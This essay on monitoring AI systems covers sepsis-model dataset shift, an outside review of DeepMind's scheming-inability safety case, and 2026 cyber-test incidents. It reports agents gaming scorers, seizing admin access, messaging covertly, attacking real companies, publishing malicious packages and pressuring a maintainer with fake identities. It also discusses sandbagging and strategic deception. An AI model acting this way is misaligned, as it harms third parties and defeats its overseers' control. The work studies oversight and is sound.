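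The chair of that committee co-wrote the letter and was presumably Karandeep Singh, its only author from Michigan. Singh also co-wrote the study by Wong and colleagues, so the two accounts are not independent. Neither gives the date of the first complaint or shows how long the committee took to decide. The letter describes the model as decommissioned, while the study describes its alerts as paused, so it is unclear whether the alerts ever came back and, if so, what test they had to pass first.

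Even so, this warning faced far fewer obstacles than the one from Thiokol's engineers. The nurses' reports reached a committee that had the power to switch the model off and apparently did so without proof that the alerts were wrong. Neither publication reports the model's accuracy in those weeks. If the nurses had needed to prove that the model was failing, the alerts would probably have continued for much longer.

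### Dataset shift

Finlayson and colleagues blame dataset shift, a mismatch between the data developers used to build a model and the data it processes in use. Before the pandemic, a fever in a hospital patient was fairly good evidence of a bacterial infection. Covid-19 also causes fever, so as the wards filled with Covid-19 patients, fever became weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis. A model that still gives fever as much weight as before will raise too many alerts.

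These patients were probably inside the model's operational design domain (ODD), since the hospital used the model for inpatients in general. But they were outside the tested envelope, because Covid-19 did not exist when Epic built the model.

The letter calls this an extreme example, and the cases in its *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* are mostly harder to notice. A model for detecting hip fractures depended on which scanner had taken the X-ray. A model for predicting deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital changed its record software. After Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programs, introduced new codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight while reported mortality fell. This suggests that the way hospitals labeled patients had changed more than how ill the patients were.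 One study found that, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time when a doctor ordered the test was more useful to a prediction model than the result. A hospital that changes its ordering routine could therefore disrupt such a model even if its patients are no different from before.

### Alert volumes at 24 hospitals

To check the nurses' impression against the number of alerts, Wong and colleagues collected the model's scores from November 3, 2019, to April 25, 2020, at 24 hospitals in four health systems in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. They aligned the data by the date of each hospital's first Covid-19 case. They counted an alert when a score reached 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. Hospitals may use other settings, so nurses may have seen a different number of alerts.

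| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before to three weeks after the first case, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled. The larger hospitals generally had an increase, while the smaller ones varied more. The nurses were therefore right about the volume of alerts, but the researchers did not check how many were correct.

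Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were no longer there, which explains part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients instead of 9%. That would account for a little under half of the increase in the share. The 410 additional alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, a less accurate model, or both.

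### Sicker patients or a failing model

Hospitals certainly had sicker patients. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023), a study of five Massachusetts hospitals, found sepsis caused by the coronavirus itself in 28% of hospitalizations of infected patients between March 2020 and November 2022. In the first three months, a third of the patients with this kind of sepsis died, compared with about 15% of those with presumed bacterial sepsis. An alert for one of these patients could correctly identify someone in serious danger. But Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had built many of their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, so the alert might still have prompted the wrong treatment. As with the runway monitors, a reviewer first has to decide what counts as a correct alert.

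The next step is to compare the alerts with what happened to the patients. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 patients. The model catches 60% of the patients with sepsis in every row. The share of patients with an alert rises from 9% to 21% in the last three rows, as it did in the 24 hospitals.

| Situation | Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct | Patients without sepsis who get an alert |
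|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 30 | 60 | 33% | 6% |
| Sicker patients only | 273 | 164 | 46 | 78% | 6% |
| Worse model only | 50 | 30 | 180 | 14% | 19% |
| Both | 100 | 60 | 150 | 29% | 17% |

If more patients have sepsis and the model is as good as before, a larger share of the alerts will be correct. If only the model has become worse, that share falls sharply, and checking the charts of 100 patients with alerts would probably be enough to reveal it. When both happen, the extra sepsis cases offset most of the fall, so the share drops only from 33% to 29%. That is too little to detect with 100 charts, although patients without sepsis are now almost three times as likely to set off an alert. To detect that increase, the reviewer also has to estimate the number of patients without sepsis, which means checking some charts of patients who had no alert.

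Patients without sepsis may also be sicker than before, so an unchanged model could give more of them high scores. The reviewer can therefore compare patients who had the same score. If 20% of patients with a certain score had sepsis before the pandemic and only 8% do now, that score now indicates a lower risk of sepsis. Making this comparison separately for patients with and without Covid-19 would help show whether the disease was responsible.

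*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a 2026 framework for hospitals, recommends similar checks, plus one for changes in the input data. Hospitals should decide in advance how much deterioration is acceptable. If a model exceeds that limit, they should recalibrate, retrain or temporarily withdraw it, and validate it again before continuing to use it.

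### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who receive many false alerts may begin to ignore alerts, including the correct ones. Sepsis models are especially likely to cause this "alert fatigue" because sepsis is uncommon even in hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) tested a sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalizations, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model caught 62% of the cases but gave about six false alerts for every correct one because of the low base rate, as in the runway example.

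The Epic model had performed worse than that in Michigan even before the pandemic. Researchers tested it on almost 40,000 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019, according to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, reports that it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it gave the patient with sepsis the higher score only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Covid-19 may therefore have worsened a model that was already weak.

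A count of false alerts doesn't prove that anyone ignored a correct one. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) describes interviews and questionnaires with 21 leaders who run these systems at 15 US medical centers. They said the main obstacles included tuning the alerts and getting clinicians to accept them, and they reported more distrust of machine-learning models than of simple rules. These managers' opinions support the idea that clinicians discount alerts, but they don't show how often this happens.

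Alert fatigue also threatens the kind of warning that worked in Michigan, because nurses who have stopped paying attention to the alerts are less likely to report an increase. A gradual change is harder to notice than a sudden doubling. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model built on intensive-care data from 2008 to 2010 that was less accurate by 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, it missed one more case of sepsis and gave seven more false alarms. Few nurses would notice that over nine years, especially as many would have changed jobs.

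### Deciding without a monitor or timely diagnoses

The Michigan committee had no runtime monitor to detect when the model was operating outside its tested conditions. The model's alerts flagged possible sepsis but gave no sign that it was being used on patients with an unfamiliar disease. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor might not have helped much, since fever and fast breathing were ordinary inputs that now had Covid-19 as a possible cause.

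Tracking the model's own alerts would have been simpler. Two weeks after the first Covid-19 case, the 24 hospitals' total number of alerts was only about 13% above its earlier average, but the share of patients with an alert had risen by two thirds. A monitor set to go off when that share passed 12% would have done so that week, probably some days before Michigan paused its alerts. But 12% is easy to pick in hindsight, and a single hospital's figures vary more than the total for 24. The committee also couldn't have learned from the monitor whether the patients or the model had changed.

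Answering that question requires diagnoses, which arrive late. Laboratories need time to grow bacteria from a blood sample, and hospitals usually assign the final diagnosis codes after a patient has left. In the 2026 test of a sepsis model, half of the patients with sepsis stayed for more than 6.8 days. A useful alert may also look false in the records if it leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis.

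Switching off the model also removes its correct alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that patients had a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used sepsis alerts. If the alerts caused that difference, switching them off could lead to more deaths. But the studies covered many kinds of alert system in emergency departments, and hospitals may have improved care in other ways when they introduced the alerts. The loss in Michigan was probably smaller, because the Epic model missed most cases and, according to DHInsights, rarely found ones that staff had not already noticed.

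Instead of switching a model off, a hospital could raise the alert threshold, though the model would then miss more cases, or restrict the model's scope by not using it for patients with suspected Covid-19. It could also run the model silently, calculating scores without showing them to clinicians. Finlayson and colleagues recommend doing this before a hospital introduces a model in a new setting, and it would work equally well for a paused model. Nurses would stop getting alerts immediately, and the committee could compare the hidden scores with diagnoses as they came in.

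### The FDA's position on monitoring

Other hospitals learned of Michigan's experience mainly through medical journals. The letter appeared in July 2021, 15 months after the hospital switched off the alerts. A regulator that collected such reports could have warned other users of the model within days.

The FDA wants makers of AI devices to monitor how the devices perform in use, but most of what it has written on the subject is advice. In draft guidance published in January 2025, it noted that performance "may change or degrade over time" and suggested that manufacturers generally have a plan for monitoring it, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next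 year*.

The agency has also asked the public what should trigger closer monitoring and how companies should respond, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. Device makers replied that existing quality-control rules, which already require them to handle complaints and collect feedback, should be enough (RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes several of them). Those rules would have suited the Michigan case, provided the hospital passed on its nurses' complaints, but they are less suited to a slow decline in performance that nobody complains about.

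US law lets a manufacturer get approval for repairs in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make to a device and the performance the changed device must achieve. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's final guidance on these plans, published in August 2025, is also nonbinding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A plan to retrain a sepsis model every year on recent patients could correct gradual drift. It would be less useful in a pandemic, because the company has to describe the changes beforehand and would have very little data on the new disease in the first weeks.

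Some hospital software falls outside all of this. In 2026 the FDA relaxed its oversight of tools whose analysis clinicians can review, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. Whether a sepsis model qualifies would depend on how well a nurse or doctor can examine the reasons for its score. The agency is at an even earlier stage with devices built on generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper contains 26 questions, some about monitoring after sale, and is not draft guidance, as Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target*.

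### The EU duty to suspend use

The EU's AI Act calls a hospital that uses an AI system a deployer and the company that supplies the system a provider. Deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them and keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think a system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the distributor or importer and the authorities.

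A hospital in Michigan's position would not need proof that the model was failing. A wave of complaints from nurses could well be enough, and the provider could then alert every other hospital with the same model. But the article requires the hospital to suspend use, without mentioning the correct alarms it would lose, and sets no test for resuming. A hospital that values those alarms might be slow to conclude that it has a reason for concern, because it would then have to switch off the whole system.

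Most medical devices that use AI count as high-risk because an outside body must assess them before sale, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The duties were due to apply to these devices from August 2027, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to August 2, 2028. High-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, such as software for screening job applicants, have until December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

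The requirements for medical devices may change as well as the date. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device makers, argued for putting the AI requirements into the existing device rules so that companies would not face two sets of obligations. The amendment did not do this, but the European Commission has separately proposed revising the device rules to limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices.

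### How many hospitals check their models

For now, an American hospital is usually the first to check the models it uses. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a national survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 79% had monitored or evaluated at least some of their models after introducing them, and 58% had done so for most or all. Another 18% didn't know. Most or all models had been checked for accuracy at 71% of these hospitals and for bias at 57%.

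According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey asked about evaluation on the hospital's own data or its health system's, so the reported evaluations are local checks, not results copied from the supplier. However, hospitals reported on themselves, and only about half of those invited replied. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025) found that small and rural hospitals were less likely to answer. The researchers adjusted for this, but hospitals that ignore a survey about their technology may also check it less.

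Newer figures measure only AI adoption. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 70% of hospitals in a 2025 survey used AI to predict risks for inpatients, the category that includes sepsis models. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI that covers monitoring, HIT Consultant reported.

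Chang and colleagues also asked who was accountable for evaluating the models. Two thirds of hospitals named a committee or task force for predictive AI, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. Three quarters named more than one group. Several reviewers may catch more problems than a single reviewer would, but each may assume that another is dealing with a complaint. Chang and colleagues didn't ask which groups could switch a model off, or whether any had done so. In Michigan, the committee that reviewed the problem could also switch the model off.

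Passing the warning on to the model's developer may be harder. In the 2024 survey, almost 17% of hospitals with machine-learning models were unsure who had developed them, up from 1% a year earlier.

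## Outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

A sepsis model does one job, so a hospital can at least say what the model is for and notice when its patients change. Google's Gemini models write software, summarize documents and operate other programs, and nobody can predict everything people will ask them to do. Researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still published a safety case covering one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in May 2025. An outside team published a review of it in April 2026. The team wanted the company to state, among other things, the conditions under which the safety case would no longer hold.

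### An argument from inability

The safety case is about scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Showing that a model has no such aims is very hard, so Mary Phuong and her colleagues at DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm even if it had them. They considered three ways a model used inside the company might do harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research, or steering people towards bad decisions.

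They argued that for any of these, the model would need both situational awareness and stealth. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment, and stealth is the ability to get around oversight. They set the bar for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company.

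The researchers wrote 11 tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. In one awareness test, a setting limits how much text the model can produce at a time, but the task requires a longer answer. The model succeeds only if it notices the limit and changes the setting. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support, where it can go faster by breaking the rules but loses points if it is caught in an occasional check.

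Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the awareness tests and on the most demanding stealth tests, such as covering its tracks. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, performed broadly like the 2.5 models, solving three of 11 awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The results were less reassuring in the decision sabotage test, where the models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected.

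### The reviewers and their access

The six reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, the nonprofit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that Phuong clarified the main claim before they started and that DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers otherwise relied on published documents. The paper reports no reply from DeepMind.

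The reviewers first read the safety case separately, so that they wouldn't influence one another. They then checked its logic, looked for ways a model could do harm without the two abilities, and wrote counter-arguments. Like Leveson, they thought a reviewer should try to show that the system is unsafe. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to create, so the paper partly demonstrates his own approach.

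The outside reviewers praised DeepMind's safety case as unusually explicit about its reasoning and weaknesses. DeepMind had already raised ten of the 20 objections they listed. But it had not said how large the remaining risks were or why it considered them acceptable.

### What the reviewers found

The reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the safety case to decide anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 without the usual safety report. The safety case appeared in May. It covers "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also leaves "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind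 meant the case only as research.

Their most important objection is that severe harm may not require much stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of bad code. In both cases, a single change got past the ordinary checks without anyone hiding it.

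These examples are weaker than they look. Both were accidents, and a company that suspects its AI of sabotage might check the AI's work more carefully. Knight's loss also falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. A better example, which they mention only in passing, is the French bank Société Générale's loss of €4.9 billion in 2008 on trades that one employee had concealed. He needed some skill at stealth to conceal them, but he probably didn't need to be the best in the world at it.

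The reviewers also thought a model might do harm with only one of the two abilities. If someone includes the relevant facts in its instructions, for example, it doesn't need to discover them. This weakens the argument considerably. Suppose DeepMind is 90% sure that the model lacks awareness and 90% sure that it lacks stealth. If harm requires both, the case fails only when both judgments are wrong, which has a probability of

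0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

if the errors are unrelated. If either ability is enough, the probability that the case fails is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

The errors may well be related, since a model that was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests, could make both judgments wrong at once. If they are related, even the original argument could fail up to 10% of the time. DeepMind had acknowledged that sandbagging was possible but offered no evidence against it. A defender could reply that sandbagging takes awareness and stealth, so a model would probably show some of both in tests before it became good enough to hide them. That is plausible if ability grows gradually and the company tests often.

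*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that Gemini models sometimes recognize that they are in a test, and that they usually behave more safely when they do. Google DeepMind has since given the problem more attention. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes a section on deliberate underperformance.

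The awareness tests covered a narrow range of problems. Nine of the 11 were variations on one problem, in which the model has to realize that it must edit a configuration file. The reviewers concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

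Repetition adds to the problem, because an assistant that handles thousands of tasks a day would get many chances to succeed. Google reported results from 50 attempts for Gemini 3 Pro, and as with the 50 dusty scenes in the Tesla example, 50 failures in a row would not rule out a true success rate of 5.8%. At that rate, however, the model would fail about 16 times for every success, and each failure would give somebody a chance to catch it. The argument therefore depends heavily on how well people watch the model, and the safety case contains little evidence about that.

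The reviewers also noted that engineers in other industries often have to show that the probability of a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. By this standard, no safety case based only on tests of a model's behavior could succeed. Companies would need evidence besides these tests, such as an understanding of how the model works internally or proof that their safeguards would contain the model.

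### Validity boundaries

The reviewers asked for "validity boundaries", explicit conditions under which a safety case no longer holds. A company would define them by the model version, the deployment and the model's abilities. It would also list events that require a new assessment, such as an update, a jump in ability or a wider deployment, and collect reports of incidents and near misses to help detect these events.

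DeepMind expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers objected that this limit was informal and not tied to anything measurable. Four months could be far too long if a new training method suddenly made the model better at planning. Still, an advantage of an expiry date is that the review takes place even if nobody has noticed a problem.

A fuller boundary for a coding assistant might read as follows:

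This safety case covers one named version of the model, which DeepMind engineers use to write code that a person approves. It does not cover use with internet access or memory between sessions. It expires after four months, or sooner if the model consistently solves two of the awareness challenges or if human reviewers miss more than one in 20 planted faults.

The details are invented, but somebody could check each condition. The last condition is in effect a safety performance indicator (SPI), because it tests the claim that people oversee the model well enough.

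Gemini 3 Pro, a later Google model, is an example of why the choice of threshold matters. Outside testers examined it in 2025 and found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts nevertheless concluded that severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Google DeepMind had repeated the tests on a similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro rather than relying only on old results. But it used the inability argument to judge a serious warning before it had set explicit criteria for how much risk from misalignment was acceptable.

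Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) reported a success rate of almost 100% on three awareness challenges that no earlier model had consistently solved, including the test with the text limit. Under the hypothetical boundary above, the safety case would have expired. DeepMind decided that the model had not reached the company's alert threshold, because the model performed inconsistently on the other challenges.

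That decision is defensible, since a model that can find one hidden setting but not another may fail in an unfamiliar environment. But if most of the tests measure the same skill, as the reviewers argued, near-perfect scores on three of them are strong evidence that the model has that skill, and its failures on other tests may have a different cause. This is another reason to publish thresholds before testing.

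### Giving the model new tools

Suppose engineers at Google use Gemini 2.5 Pro as a coding assistant that keeps no memory between sessions, and a person approves each code change. Google then gives it persistent memory, access to internal documents and a tool that deploys changes directly to live services. The model is the same, but four claims in the safety case need new evidence.

| Claim | Effect of the new tools | Evidence needed |
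|---|---|---|
| The model lacks basic situational awareness | Documents may describe how staff monitor it, and it can collect such facts over weeks | Tests of the whole assistant over many sessions |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | It can divide a harmful change into steps that each look harmless | Stealth tests with the new tools, and a comparison with people who have the same tools |
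| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth | A change can reach live services before anyone reads it | A new analysis of how much stealth is enough |
| People oversee the model at least as closely as they oversee employees | Nobody approves each change | Trials that measure how many planted faults people and monitoring software catch, and how quickly |

The old test results remain accurate for the conditions in which DeepMind obtained them, but they now support weaker conclusions. The change to the third claim would be especially easy to miss. The model now needs less stealth to do harm, though it is no stealthier than before, and repeating the original tests would not reveal this. A small change, such as adding a calculator, would hardly affect any of the claims.

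The reviewers made a similar point by dividing a deployed assistant into 11 components, including its memory, tools, monitoring software and the people who approve its work. They wrote that DeepMind had tested only one, the model. This is slightly unfair, because the tests let the model act as an agent that could read and edit files. But they did not test the agent Google's employees would use, with its particular permissions and safeguards.

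One of the reviewers' scenarios involved an agent in a badly configured test environment with internet access. Within months, several companies' models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests.

### Comparison with an operational design domain

The part of a validity boundary that describes the deployment works much like an operational design domain (ODD). A company can list the permitted users, tools and network connections, and software can enforce the list, as a map can keep a driverless taxi off certain roads. An attempt to use a forbidden tool is a clear boundary warning. The company can also restrict the scope quickly by withdrawing a tool, without retraining the model.

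Listing the permitted tasks is much harder. People use a general-purpose model for things its developers never considered, and a single permitted tool, such as a programming environment, can be used for almost any task. If the company excluded every task it had not tested, the model would lose much of its value.

Even the wording of a request can affect whether a model schemes. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini models did coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code and had opportunities to scheme. They did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when prompts encouraged them to be more goal-directed or gave them a hidden goal. The experiment measured the models' willingness to scheme, not their ability. A boundary that listed only users and tools would not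 distinguish between use with and without such prompts.

The comparison with cars is weakest for limits on a model's abilities. A car can measure rain with a separate sensor, but a company can learn what a model can do only by testing the model itself, and the model may perform badly because of a poor prompt or on purpose.

Improving a model also weakens an argument from inability, whereas a car's safety case usually becomes stronger when the car gets better at detecting pedestrians. Developers are constantly trying to improve their models, and the reviewers pointed out that awareness of context, planning and an understanding of other minds all make a model more useful to customers. Google can therefore undermine the safety case through ordinary product development, without anyone using the model in an unapproved place.

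### When companies must reassess a model

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the company's rules for severe risks, requires an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version of the model needs another assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the company believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Staff run lighter checks after further training to help them decide whether a new assessment is needed.

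The rules do not list new tools, memory or permissions as separate reasons to reassess. Google tries to test models with the kinds of tools that people are likely to add, so it may anticipate some of these changes. But the coding assistant in the example could gain access to live services without triggering a new assessment, unless somebody judged that the tools amounted to a meaningful new capability.

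Version 3.1 also introduced a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, the abilities in the original safety case. At this level, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from sensitive uses inside Google, and add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. These requirements are firmer than the exploratory approach Google used for Gemini 3 Pro.

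However, the company requires a safety case only at a higher, "critical" level. The lower level's definition is almost the same as that of an exploratory critical level in the previous rules, so Google now has a more definite response to these abilities but places them in a less severe category. A model that reaches neither level counts as acceptable without a safety case. A finding that a model lacks dangerous abilities can therefore end the process, so it is important to know when that finding expires.

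Google DeepMind published these rules ten days before the date on the external review, so they are not a response to the published paper, but it is unclear whether the draft influenced them. The rules allow staff to update a safety case in response to incidents and other information from use, but they don't require each case to state when it stops being valid.

Under the rules, the "appropriate governance function" decides whether to accept a risk. Google (2026) identifies DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. As at Waymo, the people who decide whether a restriction is necessary work for the company that would bear its cost.

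The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to what the reviewers asked for on deployment, because it covers a model's tools and features as well as the model itself. It applies to significant changes in how the company offers an existing model, such as adding major features or letting customers train it further, if the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. Someone at OpenAI still has to judge when that is the case. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

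Anthropic's policy once used more measurable triggers. From October 2024, it called for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which includes gains from better training methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The February 2026 version put more weight on risk reports, which the company is to publish every three to six months. Regular reports can catch gradual changes that no single update would reveal, but a powerful tool added the day after a report could go unexamined for months unless another rule covers it.

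Anthropic has also had outside reviews, including one published in March 2026 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The six reviewers of the DeepMind safety case had less contact with the developer. DeepMind expected the case to hold for four months, but they published their review almost a year after it appeared, when Google had already released two newer Gemini models. Their work took three months, so even if they had started on the day the case appeared, most of the four months would have passed before they finished. To influence a release, outside reviewers would need access while the company is still developing the model.

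## Cybersecurity tests in 2026 that reached real systems

Testing a model for dangerous abilities, especially hacking, can itself be dangerous. In a common exercise called capture the flag, an AI agent has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. To measure everything the model can do, testers often switch off the filters that stop the public version from helping with cyberattacks. The exercise is then safe only if the agent can't reach anyone else's computers, or leaves them alone when it can.

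In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had attacked real companies or people. OpenAI and Anthropic had assumed their agents were isolated. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and assumed they would use it only to fetch tools.

### OpenAI's outage and restart

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. For an estimated 30–40% of the programs, that weakness doesn't allow a break-in, so many agents had an impossible task. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), these agents often looked for a way to cheat the automatic scorer instead.

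A warning came on July 4, when agents used an internal software service so heavily that it went down. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day and paused some tests. Agents had gained administrator access to the service, first on June 26 by OpenAI's account, and were also using it to leave one another messages. On July 6 OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages, and on July 7 it approved a restart.

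The warning quickly reached people who could stop the tests, and they did. But the repair dealt with administrator access, while agents needed only ordinary permissions to exchange messages, and by July 8 they were doing so again. Waymo's first freeway repair had a similar weakness, because it was better suited to the failure the company had just seen than to the next one.

Over the following days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for information about the scorer. They had already worked out how to produce answers it would accept, but they expected it to check the record of their work too, a check OpenAI had not set up.

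A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13, nine days after the outage. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. It has since deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the agents.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described attacks that the company found by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. The same outside partner had built all the tests. Every prompt included a statement that the model, Claude, had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. None of the prompts listed the systems Claude was allowed to attack, so the false statement about internet access was the only written limit. TechSpot attributed the incidents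 to a misunderstanding involving Anthropic.

In one test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they were all security companies' scanners. The model used credentials from one of them to enter that company's live database. The repository removed the package within an hour, but Anthropic learned of the attack only from a scan it ran later.

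In four runs, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It deleted a user account in one of those runs. An internal research model broke into other organizations' systems after its own target shut down on schedule, and stopped when it recognized a real company.

The fourth incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, recognized that it could no longer complete the task, and tried to abort, but a second misconfiguration kept the abort command from working. It tried to quit seven more times. During the run, it also broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. No one was there to see its eight attempts to quit, which were clear boundary warnings.

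Anthropic found this transcript in August, about seven months late, while collecting material for METR. Its first scan had missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic reported in September that it had then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. It notified everyone affected.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out changes on August 31, including closer monitoring, stronger isolation, and requirements for outside partners to meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The company also added its first test that uses a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution.

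### AISI's open internet connection

AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

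The unsanctioned actions began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the test began investigating within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Their response came as much as three days after the first unsanctioned action because the monitoring covered AISI's network in general and nobody had built a monitor for the test itself.

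AISI had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it admitted that it was too slow to revisit that judgment as models improved. The judgment lacked the kind of validity boundary that reviewers had wanted for DeepMind's safety case. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but this only partly explains the behavior, since agents with correct instructions sometimes did the same.

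AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users the model had contacted. AISI published its report on August 4. Its testers must now justify internet access each time, and it is introducing live monitoring and checks that every task has a permitted solution. AISI published an update on its security changes on October 1.

### Evidence that the surroundings were real

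In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September the company had changed its mind and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

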